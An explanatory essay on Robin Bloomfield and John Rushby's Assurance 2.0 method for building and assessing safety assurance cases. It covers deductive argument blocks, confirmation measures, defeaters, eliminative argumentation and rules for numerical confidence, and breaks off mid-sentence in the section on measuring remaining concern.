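# Confidence and defeaters in Assurance 2.0: the work of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby

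## How an Assurance 2.0 case is built and when its argument counts as sound

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Developers write the case, and assessors read it before deciding whether the system, such as a reactor protection system or an aircraft's flight controls, may go into service. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building such cases and judging how much confidence they deserve. Its main requirement is that the argument come close to a logical proof.

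Assurance 2.0 draws on the careers of both Bloomfield and Rushby, which they describe briefly in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). Robin Bloomfield worked for Britain's nationalised electricity company on how to assess software proposed for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and then founded the consultancy Adelard with Peter Froome. He is also a professor in the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London. John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International in California, has a background in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

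Their papers need to be read in order because the later ones correct the earlier ones, though the logical side of the method has changed far less than the numerical side. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the main ideas in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They published a long technical report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, in June 2022 and revised it in May 2024. That same month they published a report with Kate Netkachova of Adelard on defeaters, their name for recorded objections to a case. The September 2024 paper condenses the technical report. In August 2025 they added a note to it saying that they no longer recommended its numerical method for general use. They published the replacement, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, in December 2025, with a further release in March 2026.

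The most critical systems need an assurance case because testing alone cannot practically justify enough confidence in them. Under US aviation guidance, catastrophic failures should be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type, which means roughly one in 10⁹ hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n failure-free hours at about 50%. Reaching 10⁹ hours this way would take some 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once. The prediction extends much further if an assurance case gives engineers good reason to believe, before testing, that the system has no critical faults. With 95% confidence in this, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely.

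The 2024 paper describes four assessments of a case: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether its defeaters have been answered, and whether the residual doubts (defeaters that the developers have knowingly left unresolved) carry a small enough risk. Logical soundness is the primary test. Probability is assessed last, and only for a case that has already been judged sound. Bloomfield and Rushby are less consistent about when to deal with defeaters. In the introduction to their 2025 report, they put logical scrutiny before the search for defeaters, but in the conclusion they put the search first. In their 2022 report, they say that the order of the logical checks and the treatment of defeaters is unimportant. Developers will go back and forth between the two anyway, since a good objection usually changes the argument.

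### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, written in ordinary language, that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, measurement or analysis, such as a test campaign, a requirements review or a formal proof about the code. Each argument step uses subclaims or evidence to support one parent claim, and the steps build up to the top claim, which states the property that the whole case is meant to establish.

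Older methods let developers shape a step however they liked. Bloomfield and Rushby allow five kinds, which they call blocks:

- Concretion replaces a general claim with a more precise one.
- Substitution moves from a claim about one property or model of the system to a claim about another, for instance from the design to the code.
- Decomposition splits a claim over a list, such as components, periods of time or hazards.
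- Calculation works out the parent claim from several subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation attaches evidence to a claim at the bottom of the argument.

The 2025 report adds a sixth block, for negating a claim. Restricting arguments to these blocks spares developers what the authors call the "bewilderment of choice" and keeps the structure simple enough for software to check.

Decomposition over hazards shows how a step works. Suppose the parent claim is that a delivery drone is safe, and that analysts have found three hazards: loss of the radio link, battery failure and a stuck motor. The step has three subclaims, each stating that the design eliminates or controls one hazard. All three could be true and the drone could still be unsafe, because the analysts missed a hazard or because two hazards together cause harm that neither would cause alone. So the step also needs a side-claim that the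 analysts found all the hazards and that the step deals with them singly and in combination. To support it, the developers might offer evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The details of the analysis stay outside the argument, which would otherwise become too large to follow.

Write W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the subclaims and C for the parent claim. The step then asserts

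(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) ⊃ C,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies". As far as logic goes, W is one more subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby keep it apart because conditions of this sort are often the main source of remaining doubt, and a reviewer should be able to find them quickly.

### Why every step should be deductive

A step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims and side-claim are. In this field, a step is called inductive if they only make the parent claim more or less likely. Assurance 2.0 calls for deductive steps throughout, a position known as natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the label as a pejorative, to say that real informal argument does not work this way. Bloomfield and Rushby say they adopt it "with pride", because their subject is assurance cases, not argument in general. They do not claim mathematical certainty,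 since the premises of a case are only reasonable or plausible and its conclusion can be no better than its premises.

A complaint like Govier's can be made in engineering. Real safety arguments are mostly inductive, and the manifesto concedes that steps in current practice often are. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Michael Holloway's tutorial, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accident, has a reputation for careful driving, and has no current troubles that might make him drive worse than usual. These are good reasons, but all four could be true of an unsafe driver. One might well think that evidence about drivers, or about software, only raises or lowers the odds, and that a format demanding entailment misdescribes it.

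They reply that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, then either the step is fallacious or some subclaim is missing. Every inductive step contains a doubt that nobody has named, and in a safety argument that doubt may be the one that matters. In the argument about Tim, they would have specialists write a separate account, called a theory, of what makes young men safe drivers, with statistics and risk factors. The case would cite the theory, with side-claims that it is credible and that it applies to Tim.

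This reply is correct, but putting a step in deductive form does not make the argument any stronger. Any inductive step becomes deductive once someone adds a side-claim that nothing else matters. Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto recommends almost exactly this as a stopgap, suggesting a "something missing here" side-claim with no evidence behind it as a standing reminder of the gap. The benefit for the drone's assessors is that anyone who distrusts the argument can see which claim to challenge. The uncertainty remains, because a diligent hazard analysis makes it only likely that the analysts found every hazard. Inductive reasoning has moved to the bottom of the case, where evidence supports claims. Bloomfield and Rushby accept it there, and say that assessing that step requires epistemology, the theory of justified belief, because logic cannot do it.

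The rule also has exceptions. The manifesto's formula is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In the May 2024 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby allow that making a step deductive may sometimes be impossible or not credible. Developers must then either record the gap as an assumption with its own justification or accept it as a residual doubt. Their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), tells developers to flag any inductive step and give it special care.

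### Valid, sound and indefeasible

An argument is valid when its parts fit together logically, regardless of what its claims mean. Because every step has the same simple form, checking validity only requires inspecting a diagram. The diagram must be connected and have a single top claim, and each branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a reference to a separately developed case or an accepted residual doubt. If a step relies on claim C, the argument beneath it must conclude C itself, not a similar claim. Clarissa/ASCE, the software tool that supports the method, makes this mismatch hard to create because the claim appears once in the diagram and both steps refer to it.

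A valid argument can still have bad premises. For example, an argument that the drone is safe because its paint is blue would pass the structural check if a photograph of the paint were attached as evidence. To call an argument sound, people must also judge its premises to be good. For each reasoning step, they read the written justification and decide whether the subclaims and side-claim entail the parent claim. For each piece of evidence, they decide whether it carries enough weight.

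Assurance 2.0 therefore depends heavily on human judgement, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. Clarissa/ASCE does not interpret the claims, and it treats every step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a reviewer can use a defeater to explain what is wrong and can attach an argument to it. The drawback is that a step nobody has read looks the same as one everybody has approved. They have also seen many cases that use words inconsistently from one claim to the next, and have experimented with using language models to translate claims into a more regular form. They hope to reduce the reviewers' work mainly by reusing theories. If most steps apply a theory that experts have already examined, reviewers can concentrate on judging whether the theory fits the system, which is a narrower task than assessing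 the whole argument afresh.

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for justification is indefeasibility, a notion from epistemology. A judgement is indefeasible when its justification is so good, and people have considered the objections so thoroughly, that no credible new information would change it. They choose this standard because fallible people cannot know that their premises are true, while a looser standard would leave room for a gap that conceals a safety flaw. Developers and assessors can also use it to decide when to stop, since they could always run another test or commission another review.

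In the manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case can be indefeasible even if some doubts remain, as long as the developers have noticed and dealt with every one. For example, a spacecraft designed to survive two faults may meet three, but its case can still be indefeasible if the developers have considered that possibility and judged the risk acceptable. Developers can't examine doubts that no one has thought of, so using indefeasibility to decide when to stop means relying on confidence that the search for objections was good enough. Two competent teams could disagree about that.

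### How evidence is weighed

Evidence enters the argument in two stages. An evidence incorporation step first supports a claim about what the evidence is ("something measured"), and a substitution step then leads to a claim about what it means ("something useful"). For example, when engineers derive tests from a system's requirements, the first claim may be that the tests achieved MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding standard for how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program), and the second that the program has no unreachable code. Engineers worry about unreachable code, such as debugging routines disabled in operation, because a fault might make it run, with unpredictable results. The second stage needs a theory connecting coverage to reachability and may also need a side-claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the side-claim is that engineers measured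 coverage on the executable code, not the source code.

The next question is how strongly the evidence E supports the useful claim C. The natural number to look at is P(C | E), the assessor's probability for the claim once the evidence is in. But this may be high only because P(C), the probability beforehand, was high already, in which case the evidence did little. Philosophers have devised confirmation measures to capture the contribution of the evidence itself. One that Bloomfield and Rushby use goes back to John Maynard Keynes:

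Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ].

Another comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false (¬C):

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ].

By Bayes' rule, Good's measure also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds on C after the evidence to the odds before it. Both measures are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim.

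Suppose an expert is neutral about a claim, giving it a probability of 0.5, and raises this to a confident 0.9 after seeing the evidence. Keynes' measure is then log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest probing further with Good's measure. This is a little harsh, because someone who starts at 0.5 can at most double that probability, so Keynes' measure cannot exceed log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, however good the evidence is. Calculating both measures for a few other cases shows how much they depend on the starting probability.

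| Probability before | Probability after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Keynes' measure ranks the move from 0.5 to 0.9 above the move from 0.9 to 0.99, while Good's ranks them the other way round. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that confirmation measures can disagree about rankings, but expect them to agree where confirmation is strong, which is what assurance looks for. That is less reassuring when the developers are competent and everyone's prior confidence is already high, because Keynes' measure is then close to zero for any evidence. The last row is a medical test that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss in another context. The test never misses the disease, but it gives a false positive in 10% of healthy people, and only 1% of the population is ill. A positive result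 scores well on both measures, yet the patient is probably healthy. A threshold on the confirmation measure would therefore not be enough by itself, and assessors also need to look at P(C | E).

This would not much trouble Bloomfield and Rushby, since they do not want a numerical threshold to serve as a rigid test. They recommend trying out numbers to sharpen one's judgement and then applying the ideas informally. In an example from the manifesto, developers need to show that their test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, is sound. They offer extensive validation against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The old validation would look just as good whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements correctly, so it cannot discriminate between the claim and its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude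 that it has no value as evidence without further information. One can see this without estimating a probability, by asking what the evidence would look like if the claim were false.

The same mathematics offers guidance on what evidence to collect next. If the developers already have evidence E₁ and are considering E₂, then

P(C | E₂ ∧ E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The left side is the boost that E₂ would give. It is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but expected if the claim is also true. After a long run of successful tests, another success is expected, so it adds little. Static analysis, which examines the code without running it, is a better choice for E₂.

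An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman raises doubt about whether people can make such judgements reliably. Subjects read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", though it cannot be. Bloomfield and Rushby side with psychologists who think the subjects were weighing evidence instead of estimating probabilities, since the description supports the part about feminism. If so, confirmation comes naturally to people, but the subjects still endorsed a claim when half of it, the bank job, had no support. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for every part of a compound claim before the claim enters an assurance case.

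None of these measures helps if the claim is the wrong one. During the Second World War the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians in New York where to add armour to its aircraft. Officers had counted the bullet holes in planes returning from combat and found 1.11 per square foot on the engines, 1.55 on the fuel system, 1.73 on the fuselage and 1.8 on the rest of the plane. The fuselage had the most damage of the named components, which suggested putting the armour there. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is already a useful claim, about survival, whereas the officers had measured damage. Writing down the measured claim separately, "the fuselage is the part of the plane with heaviest damage", exposes the gap between the two claims and the fact that the sample included only planes that had returned. The counts support the claim that the fuselage can take the heaviest damage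 without bringing the plane down. Planes with badly damaged engines were missing from the data because they had crashed, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes. His inference also depends on a side-claim that should be written down, that enemy fire hit the engines about as often per square foot as the rest of the plane.

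## How objections are recorded, tested and settled

### From a doubt to an outcome

The logical test depends on human judgement, and people who have spent years building a system tend to favour evidence that it is safe. Defeaters mainly guard against this confirmation bias. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, ask developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own case and investigate them vigorously. Assessors can raise doubts too, sometimes only to get a clearer explanation. The three authors say a defeater threatens an argument much as a hazard threatens a system. Investigating a defeater may also reveal a hazard that the analysts had missed.

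A defeater usually starts as a vague doubt. A reviewer of the drone case might attach one to the side-claim that the analysts found all the hazards, and write "I think there's something missing here". In Clarissa/ASCE it appears as a red oval, which can point at a claim, a reasoning step, a piece of evidence or another defeater. Later somebody either dismisses the doubt or makes it more specific, perhaps by objecting that the analysts considered only daylight flights. The investigation is recorded in a subcase, an ordinary assurance argument with the objection as its top claim.

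If the subcase is sound, the objection is right and the defeater is sustained. The developers must then change the argument and perhaps the drone, for instance by adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition in flight and masks it. Afterwards they can mark the defeater as addressed, which turns it into a comment. But later readers may struggle to understand an objection to an argument that no longer exists, so the developers can instead rewrite the subcase to show why the objection fails against the new argument.

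If an objection is a false alarm, developers refute it with contrary evidence or with a second defeater that challenges the first. The refuted objection no longer affects the argument, but developers can keep it as commentary for anyone who later has the same worry. Finally, developers can accept a real flaw as a residual doubt if its risk is small enough.

People disagree about whether assessors should see the refuted objections. Bloomfield and colleagues quote Shankar, a colleague, that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", but they also think assessors may want to know that the developers considered other views. Clarissa/ASCE can hide or show the objections. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Some feared that even resolved defeaters would invite undue criticism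 from readers unfamiliar with the technique.

### How a challenge spreads through the argument

In an argument without defeaters, each claim is either unsupported or true, meaning that a complete argument supports it. Defeaters require a third value, false, because developers need a way to show that an objection is wrong. The rules also distinguish exploratory defeaters, which call part of the case into question, from exact defeaters, which state the negation of the claim they point to.

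| Part of the argument | Value of the claim above it, or of the claim it challenges |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning step | True if the side-claim and all subclaims are true; otherwise unsupported |
| Exploratory defeater | Unaffected if the defeater is false; unsupported if the defeater is true or unsupported |
| Exact defeater | False if the defeater is true; true if the defeater is false; otherwise unsupported |

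At the bottom of the argument, an assumption counts as true, and a claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported. A useful claim drawn from evidence counts as true if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is neutral, and false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, for example when tests reveal failures.

A true exploratory defeater makes its target unsupported rather than false, because the target may still be true. Suppose the drone's analysts considered only daylight flights. Nobody should rely on the claim that they found all the hazards, but they may have found them all if flying in the dark adds none.

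An uninvestigated doubt has the same effect, overriding whatever support the claim already has. A reviewer can therefore reopen a finished case with one sentence. This is a cautious default for a safety argument, but it gives a trivial doubt the same force as a serious one. People have to judge which objections are relevant and which to investigate first, a problem that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses for AI systems.

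The value "false" cannot pass upward through an ordinary step. Such a step asserts A ⊃ B, where A is the side-claim and subclaims taken together and B is the parent claim. Inferring ¬A ⊃ ¬B from this is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. In the earlier example about test coverage, the program has no unreachable code if the tests achieve MC/DC, but it may also have none if they fall short, since the engineers may have written too few tests. When A is false, the parent claim therefore becomes unsupported, not false. Inferring that B is false would be legitimate if A and B were equivalent, but Clarissa/ASCE cannot detect an equivalence because it does not interpret the claims.

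Logicians have systems for reasoning with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins", which determine what to conclude when premises conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues aim only to identify the contested parts of an assurance case, because a conflict there means that the work is unfinished. Their rules do this imperfectly, since they spread doubt only upward. A challenge to a definition near the top may make everything below it irrelevant, and Bloomfield and colleagues know of no uncontested rule for deciding which parts to reopen.

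### The electric light

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Three subclaims support it: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK, and the wiring is OK. There is also a side-claim that these are the only cases to consider. If all four are true, so is the top claim.

Someone then attaches an exploratory defeater to the side-claim, objecting that the three cases are insufficient because the light might work now and fail soon. The subcase for this objection lists three possibilities: the bulb, the switch or the wiring is OK now but will not last. Any one of them would be enough to sustain the objection. The developers answer the possibility about the bulb with an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", which they can support by showing either that the bulb is an LED or that its label promises 10,000 hours. The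 values then work out as follows:

1. The evidence shows that the bulb is an LED, so "the bulb has a long life" is true.
2. This is an exact defeater, so the claim that the bulb will wear out is false.
3. Nobody has examined how long the switch and the wiring will last, so those two possibilities are unsupported.
4. None of the three possibilities is true, so the objection is unsupported.
5. An unsupported exploratory defeater makes its target unsupported, so the side-claim loses its support, and the top claim with it.

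The top claim has lost its support, although nobody has proved the objection. Bloomfield and colleagues would now define "OK" to include working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use, and argue separately about the present and the future. The argument about the future would restate the material about wear as positive claims. They admit that they included the LED example to show the rules in use. In practice, a developer would grant that the light could fail soon and revise the case at once.

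When Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their May 2024 report, Clarissa/ASCE could not yet reason with false claims. In their September paper, they describe a plugin that uses this method to check a case containing defeaters and shows which parts are in question.

### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers build a whole case out of refuted objections. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea in the twentieth century. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied it to assurance cases, and their approach became eliminative argumentation.

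Bloomfield and Rushby sort defeaters by which part of an argument they attack. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, Harry is said to be a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. An undermining defeater contradicts the evidence (he was born in London). An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion (both his parents were foreigners when he was born). A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion (he has renounced his citizenship), and is the only one of the three that would show Harry is not British.

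Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting eliminated defeaters. If developers have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the claim has a "Baconian probability" of i/n, read as "i out of n". It does not reduce like a fraction, because 2/4 means two doubts remain and 1/2 means one does.

In their example, the claim is that none of a program's four blocks of code contains an error so gross that every run of the block would reveal it. One test runs three of the blocks successfully, which eliminates three of the four rebutting defeaters. A short proof eliminates the only undercutting defeater. The fourth rebutting defeater and three undermining defeaters are still open, including the possibility that the test oracle is wrong, so the score is 4/8. If each block had a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the ordinary probability that the program has none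 would be 0.996 before the test and 0.999 after it. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it explains why the test should increase confidence.

The count is useful for tracking outstanding work, but it is a poor measure of confidence. It treats all defeaters alike. Goodenough and colleagues concede that it should reflect how likely or important each one is, but leave this to later work. Diemert and colleagues point out that confidence is supposed to rise with each resolved defeater, but nobody has defined by how much. The score also depends on how the developers divide up the argument. The four-block program has only two paths, and the test covers one of them, so an argument about paths would score 1/2 on rebutting defeaters, while the argument about blocks scores 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues accept that scores from different arguments cannot be compared. A developer could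 also improve a score by listing trivial doubts and refuting them.

In Assurance 2.0, refuting an exploratory defeater does not strengthen the argument. The effort counts only towards the human judgement that the case is indefeasible.

### Elimination inside Assurance 2.0

Developers who like eliminative argumentation can still use it in Assurance 2.0. They attach an exact defeater to a positive claim and try to refute the defeater. For the claim "the light is OK", the exact defeater is "the light is not OK", and the reasons beneath it are that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. The developers have to tell Clarissa/ASCE that the two claims are negations of each other.

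The reasons need "or" because a single fault is enough to make the light fail. If X, Y and Z state that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, then by a standard law of logic

¬(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ≡ ¬X ∨ ¬Y ∨ ¬Z,

where ∨ means "or" and ≡ means "is equivalent to". Clarissa/ASCE has a separate block for this, disjunctive decomposition, which makes the parent claim true if the side-claim and at least one subclaim are true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported.

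"Or" is rarely right in a positive argument. Suppose a system has two redundant units, A and B, and needs only one of them. If the argument used "A works or B works", the developers could complete it by discussing only A, although nobody knows in advance which unit will survive. They need to cover A working alone, B working alone and both working together, since two working units might interfere with each other. Bloomfield and colleagues know of one exception, a reusable template such as the argument about the LED or the label, where each installation uses only one branch.

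Refuting all the reasons proves the claim only if the list of reasons is complete. In the decomposition, any of the three faults would make the light fail, but a light with none of them could still fail in a power cut. Inferring that the light works because it has none of these faults would be denying the antecedent again. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this inference is valid only if the implication also holds in the other direction, so that the light fails if and only if one of the listed faults is present. An eliminative argument therefore needs the same side-claim as a positive one, that there is nothing else to consider.

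The May 2024 rules do not let the developers finish this argument. Even after they have refuted all three reasons, the "or" block leaves "the light is not OK" unsupported rather than false, so "the light is OK" is unsupported too. For such equivalences, the authors generally advise using another exact defeater. Here it would state that the light is not faulty, and the developers would support it with claims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, which is the positive argument they had set out to avoid. The problem would be solved by a rule that let "false" pass upward when a side-claim establishes that the list of reasons is complete.

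Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments. They offer little justification for this in the report beyond the remark that regulated industries already have several layers of review to correct undue optimism. The preference fits the view in the September 2024 paper that confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and how its design deals with hazards, which a list of refuted faults may not provide. But they accept that some people find elimination more persuasive and that arguing the opposite side helps prevent complacency.

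Users of the eliminative method are more enthusiastic. In a 2019 account, the software company BlackBerry QNX argues that the method puts confirmation bias to good use, because an engineer asked to argue that a system is unsafe will look for faults. Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce reported successful use on real systems in 2020. Both also worked on a public example from 2023, a safety case by Millet, Diemert and colleagues for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The case has 509 nodes and took about three months to write, and CERN experts helped to validate it. The method is clearly practical on this scale, but neither BlackBerry QNX nor Diemert and Joyce are neutral parties.

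Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used defeaters in some form. One recalled that the first attempt at doubting a product's safety case revealed about 25 problems that the cases for earlier releases had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, and it does not show whether the eliminative format revealed the problems or whether an instruction to look for faults, which Assurance 2.0 also gives, would have been enough. Practitioners complained that they had no rule for when to stop looking. They also found that they could often reword a claim as a defeater and then refute it, which might inflate confidence.

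### Doubts that stay in the case

Some objections are correct but not worth removing. For example, people may make mistakes when they trace requirements by hand. The logical rules treat an accepted residual doubt as a false defeater and so ignore it, which means that the developers have to justify ignoring it. They must consider how likely it is that they were wrong to accept the doubt, together with the worst that could follow, and show that this risk is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes:

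- A significant risk is above the threshold by itself. Developers cannot accept it and must eliminate or mitigate it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold by itself, but many such risks might exceed it together.
- Minor risks are manageable as a group if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- Risks are negligible if even a large number of the same kind stay below it, as warnings about programming style might.

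Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the final assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a minor risk comes from static analysis, where the software cannot settle every question about the code and people have to review the rest. They say that 10 such unresolved items might be acceptable, but not 100. Suppose each review has a one in 200 chance of letting a real fault through. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of missing at least one fault is about 5% for 10 items and 39% for 100. But a reviewer who misunderstands the code may repeat the same mistake every time, which would make the number of items a poor guide to the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby do not say where the threshold should lie or how to add up severities, so each project has to decide both.

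### Searching for defeaters

All these procedures begin after somebody thinks of an objection. In the May 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues left the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. In September, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they were still exploring ways to generate useful kinds of defeater, possibly automatically. This is a serious gap in a method in which developers are supposed to stop when no credible objection remains.

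The team behind Clarissa has tried using logic programming to find contradictions and omissions in assurance cases. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) break each claim into an object, a property and an environment, which software then checks. Their example is an argument that Tim is a safe driver. The case claims he has had no accidents, but a testimonial might mention a minor one, and nothing in the case concerns the condition of his car. Software could detect the contradiction from the case itself, but to detect the omission it would need a rule that a safe journey requires a roadworthy car.

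A checklist of known kinds of defeater is a simpler aid. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, operating conditions and invalid evidence. One of their defeaters, for the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for the flight, is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". The researchers found only six usable safety arguments, in ten papers, and they warn that a list drawn from past work may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new risks. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, add a standard form for recording who raised a defeater, why, how the developers resolved it and what risk remains. This should help auditors judge how thorough a search for defeaters was, though the researchers have not yet tested the cards with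 users.

Language models can generate many objections, but people disagree about which ones are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 defeaters that a model generated for a car's cruise control and for the CERN case. Two experts rated how well each defeater stated a flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software on the defeaters that the experts had rated alike. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. The software therefore predicts expert ratings fairly well, but this does not show that it can recognise objections that expose a real flaw.

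Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 objection by Patrick Graydon of NASA. He found that work of this kind redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in an argument's logic, and suggested that a generic search for them may not replace safety analysis. One of the defeaters generated for the CERN case, that the case relies totally on one system to detect dangerous beam losses, fits his description. An ordinary hazard analysis should already have covered this single point of failure.

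## How a numerical confidence is calculated

### Probabilities inside and outside the argument

Soundness has no degrees. If developers replace MC/DC testing with a less demanding kind of coverage, reviewers may still judge the argument sound, but they will have less confidence in its conclusion. Developers deliberately make such savings on less critical systems. Under DO-178C, the guidance for software in civil aircraft, developers must break high-level requirements down into low-level ones at levels A to C, but at the less critical level D they may argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby want a number for confidence so that developers can weigh the savings against the confidence lost.

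A probability can appear in an assurance case in two ways. An internal probability is part of a claim, such as "the system fails on fewer than one demand in a million", and the argument supports that claim with a theory of reliability. An external probability is the assessors' confidence that a claim is true, and the claim may contain no number. Being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults is different from claiming that it is 99.9% reliable. If a decision depends on a particular failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting the rate inside the claim.

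External confidence can still support a prediction about failures. Let c be the confidence that a system has no critical faults, and f the chance that a faulty system fails on any one demand. If the demands are independent, the probability of surviving n of them is

c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The first term does not shrink as n grows. With c = 0.9, the chance of never having a critical failure is at least 90%, however long the system runs. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that useful predictions of this kind need c to be above 0.9, and that values that high may be hard to reach with their own method of calculating confidence.

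Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for sound arguments. They think other methods gave implausible results because they used a single number to measure both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In the argument from the drone's blue paint, for example, nobody doubts the photograph, so a calculation that started from confidence in the evidence could end with high confidence in the drone.

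### Multiplying confidences or adding doubts

The calculation begins at the leaves of the argument, where assessors estimate the probability of each assumption and, for evidence E, P(C | E), where C is the useful claim. They can ignore accepted residual doubts, as the logical test does, or give them a number too. They then work upward, calculating confidence one argument step at a time.

From 2022 to 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby offered two rules for a step with side-claim W and subclaims S₁ to Sₙ. The first multiplies:

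conf(C) = conf(W) × conf(S₁) × … × conf(Sₙ).

Strictly, the probability that W and S are both true is P(W) × P(S | W), and assessors have estimated only P(S). Bloomfield and Rushby argued that the two are the same in a sound case, because people judge each claim on the understanding that the rest of the case is true. They recognised that some readers would find this too bold, so their second rule adds the probabilistic doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

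doubt(C) ≤ doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ).

This bound holds no matter how the claims depend on one another. When doubts are small, the two rules nearly agree. If three subclaims and a side-claim each have a confidence of 0.99, both rules give 0.96. If each has a confidence of 0.9, one rule gives 0.66 and the other 0.60. In 2022, Bloomfield and Rushby expected any reasonable estimate to lie between the two results.

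Both results fall quickly as an argument grows. If every step has three subclaims and a side-claim, and every leaf has a confidence of 0.99, the product is 0.96 after one level, 0.85 after two, about 0.52 after three and less than 0.1 after four. Adding the doubts instead gives a confidence of zero at the fourth level.

A worse problem is that multiplying at every step makes confidence in the top claim equal to the product of all the leaf confidences, so rearranging the reasoning above the leaves doesn't change the result. Deleting a branch raises the result, because it removes a number below one from the product. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code. If the developers add static analysis that gives 90% confidence in the same claim, the product drops to 85.5%.

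Bloomfield and Rushby described these effects in their 2024 paper and argued that the numbers were still relevant. Deleting a branch usually leaves a step that is no longer deductive, so the developers have to repair the argument, and the remaining evidence may deserve less confidence once it has to support a different claim. Assessors could also override the calculated values. But then much of the useful information comes from the assessors' adjustments and little from the formula.

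Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules for general use in August 2025. They explained in their December report that confidence in the top claim always came out very low and that the shape of the argument made almost no difference to the result. They still use the rules as a supplementary check, because a single weak subclaim lowers the result sharply, and they keep multiplication for steps in which each subclaim depends on the one before.

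### Measuring how much concern remains

The replacement takes account of why each subclaim is in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby define a concern as a possible scenario in which the parent claim is false. Assessors imagine the scenarios consistent with what they know and judge how probable each one is. Evidence eliminates some of these concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the proportion eliminated. The general formula is

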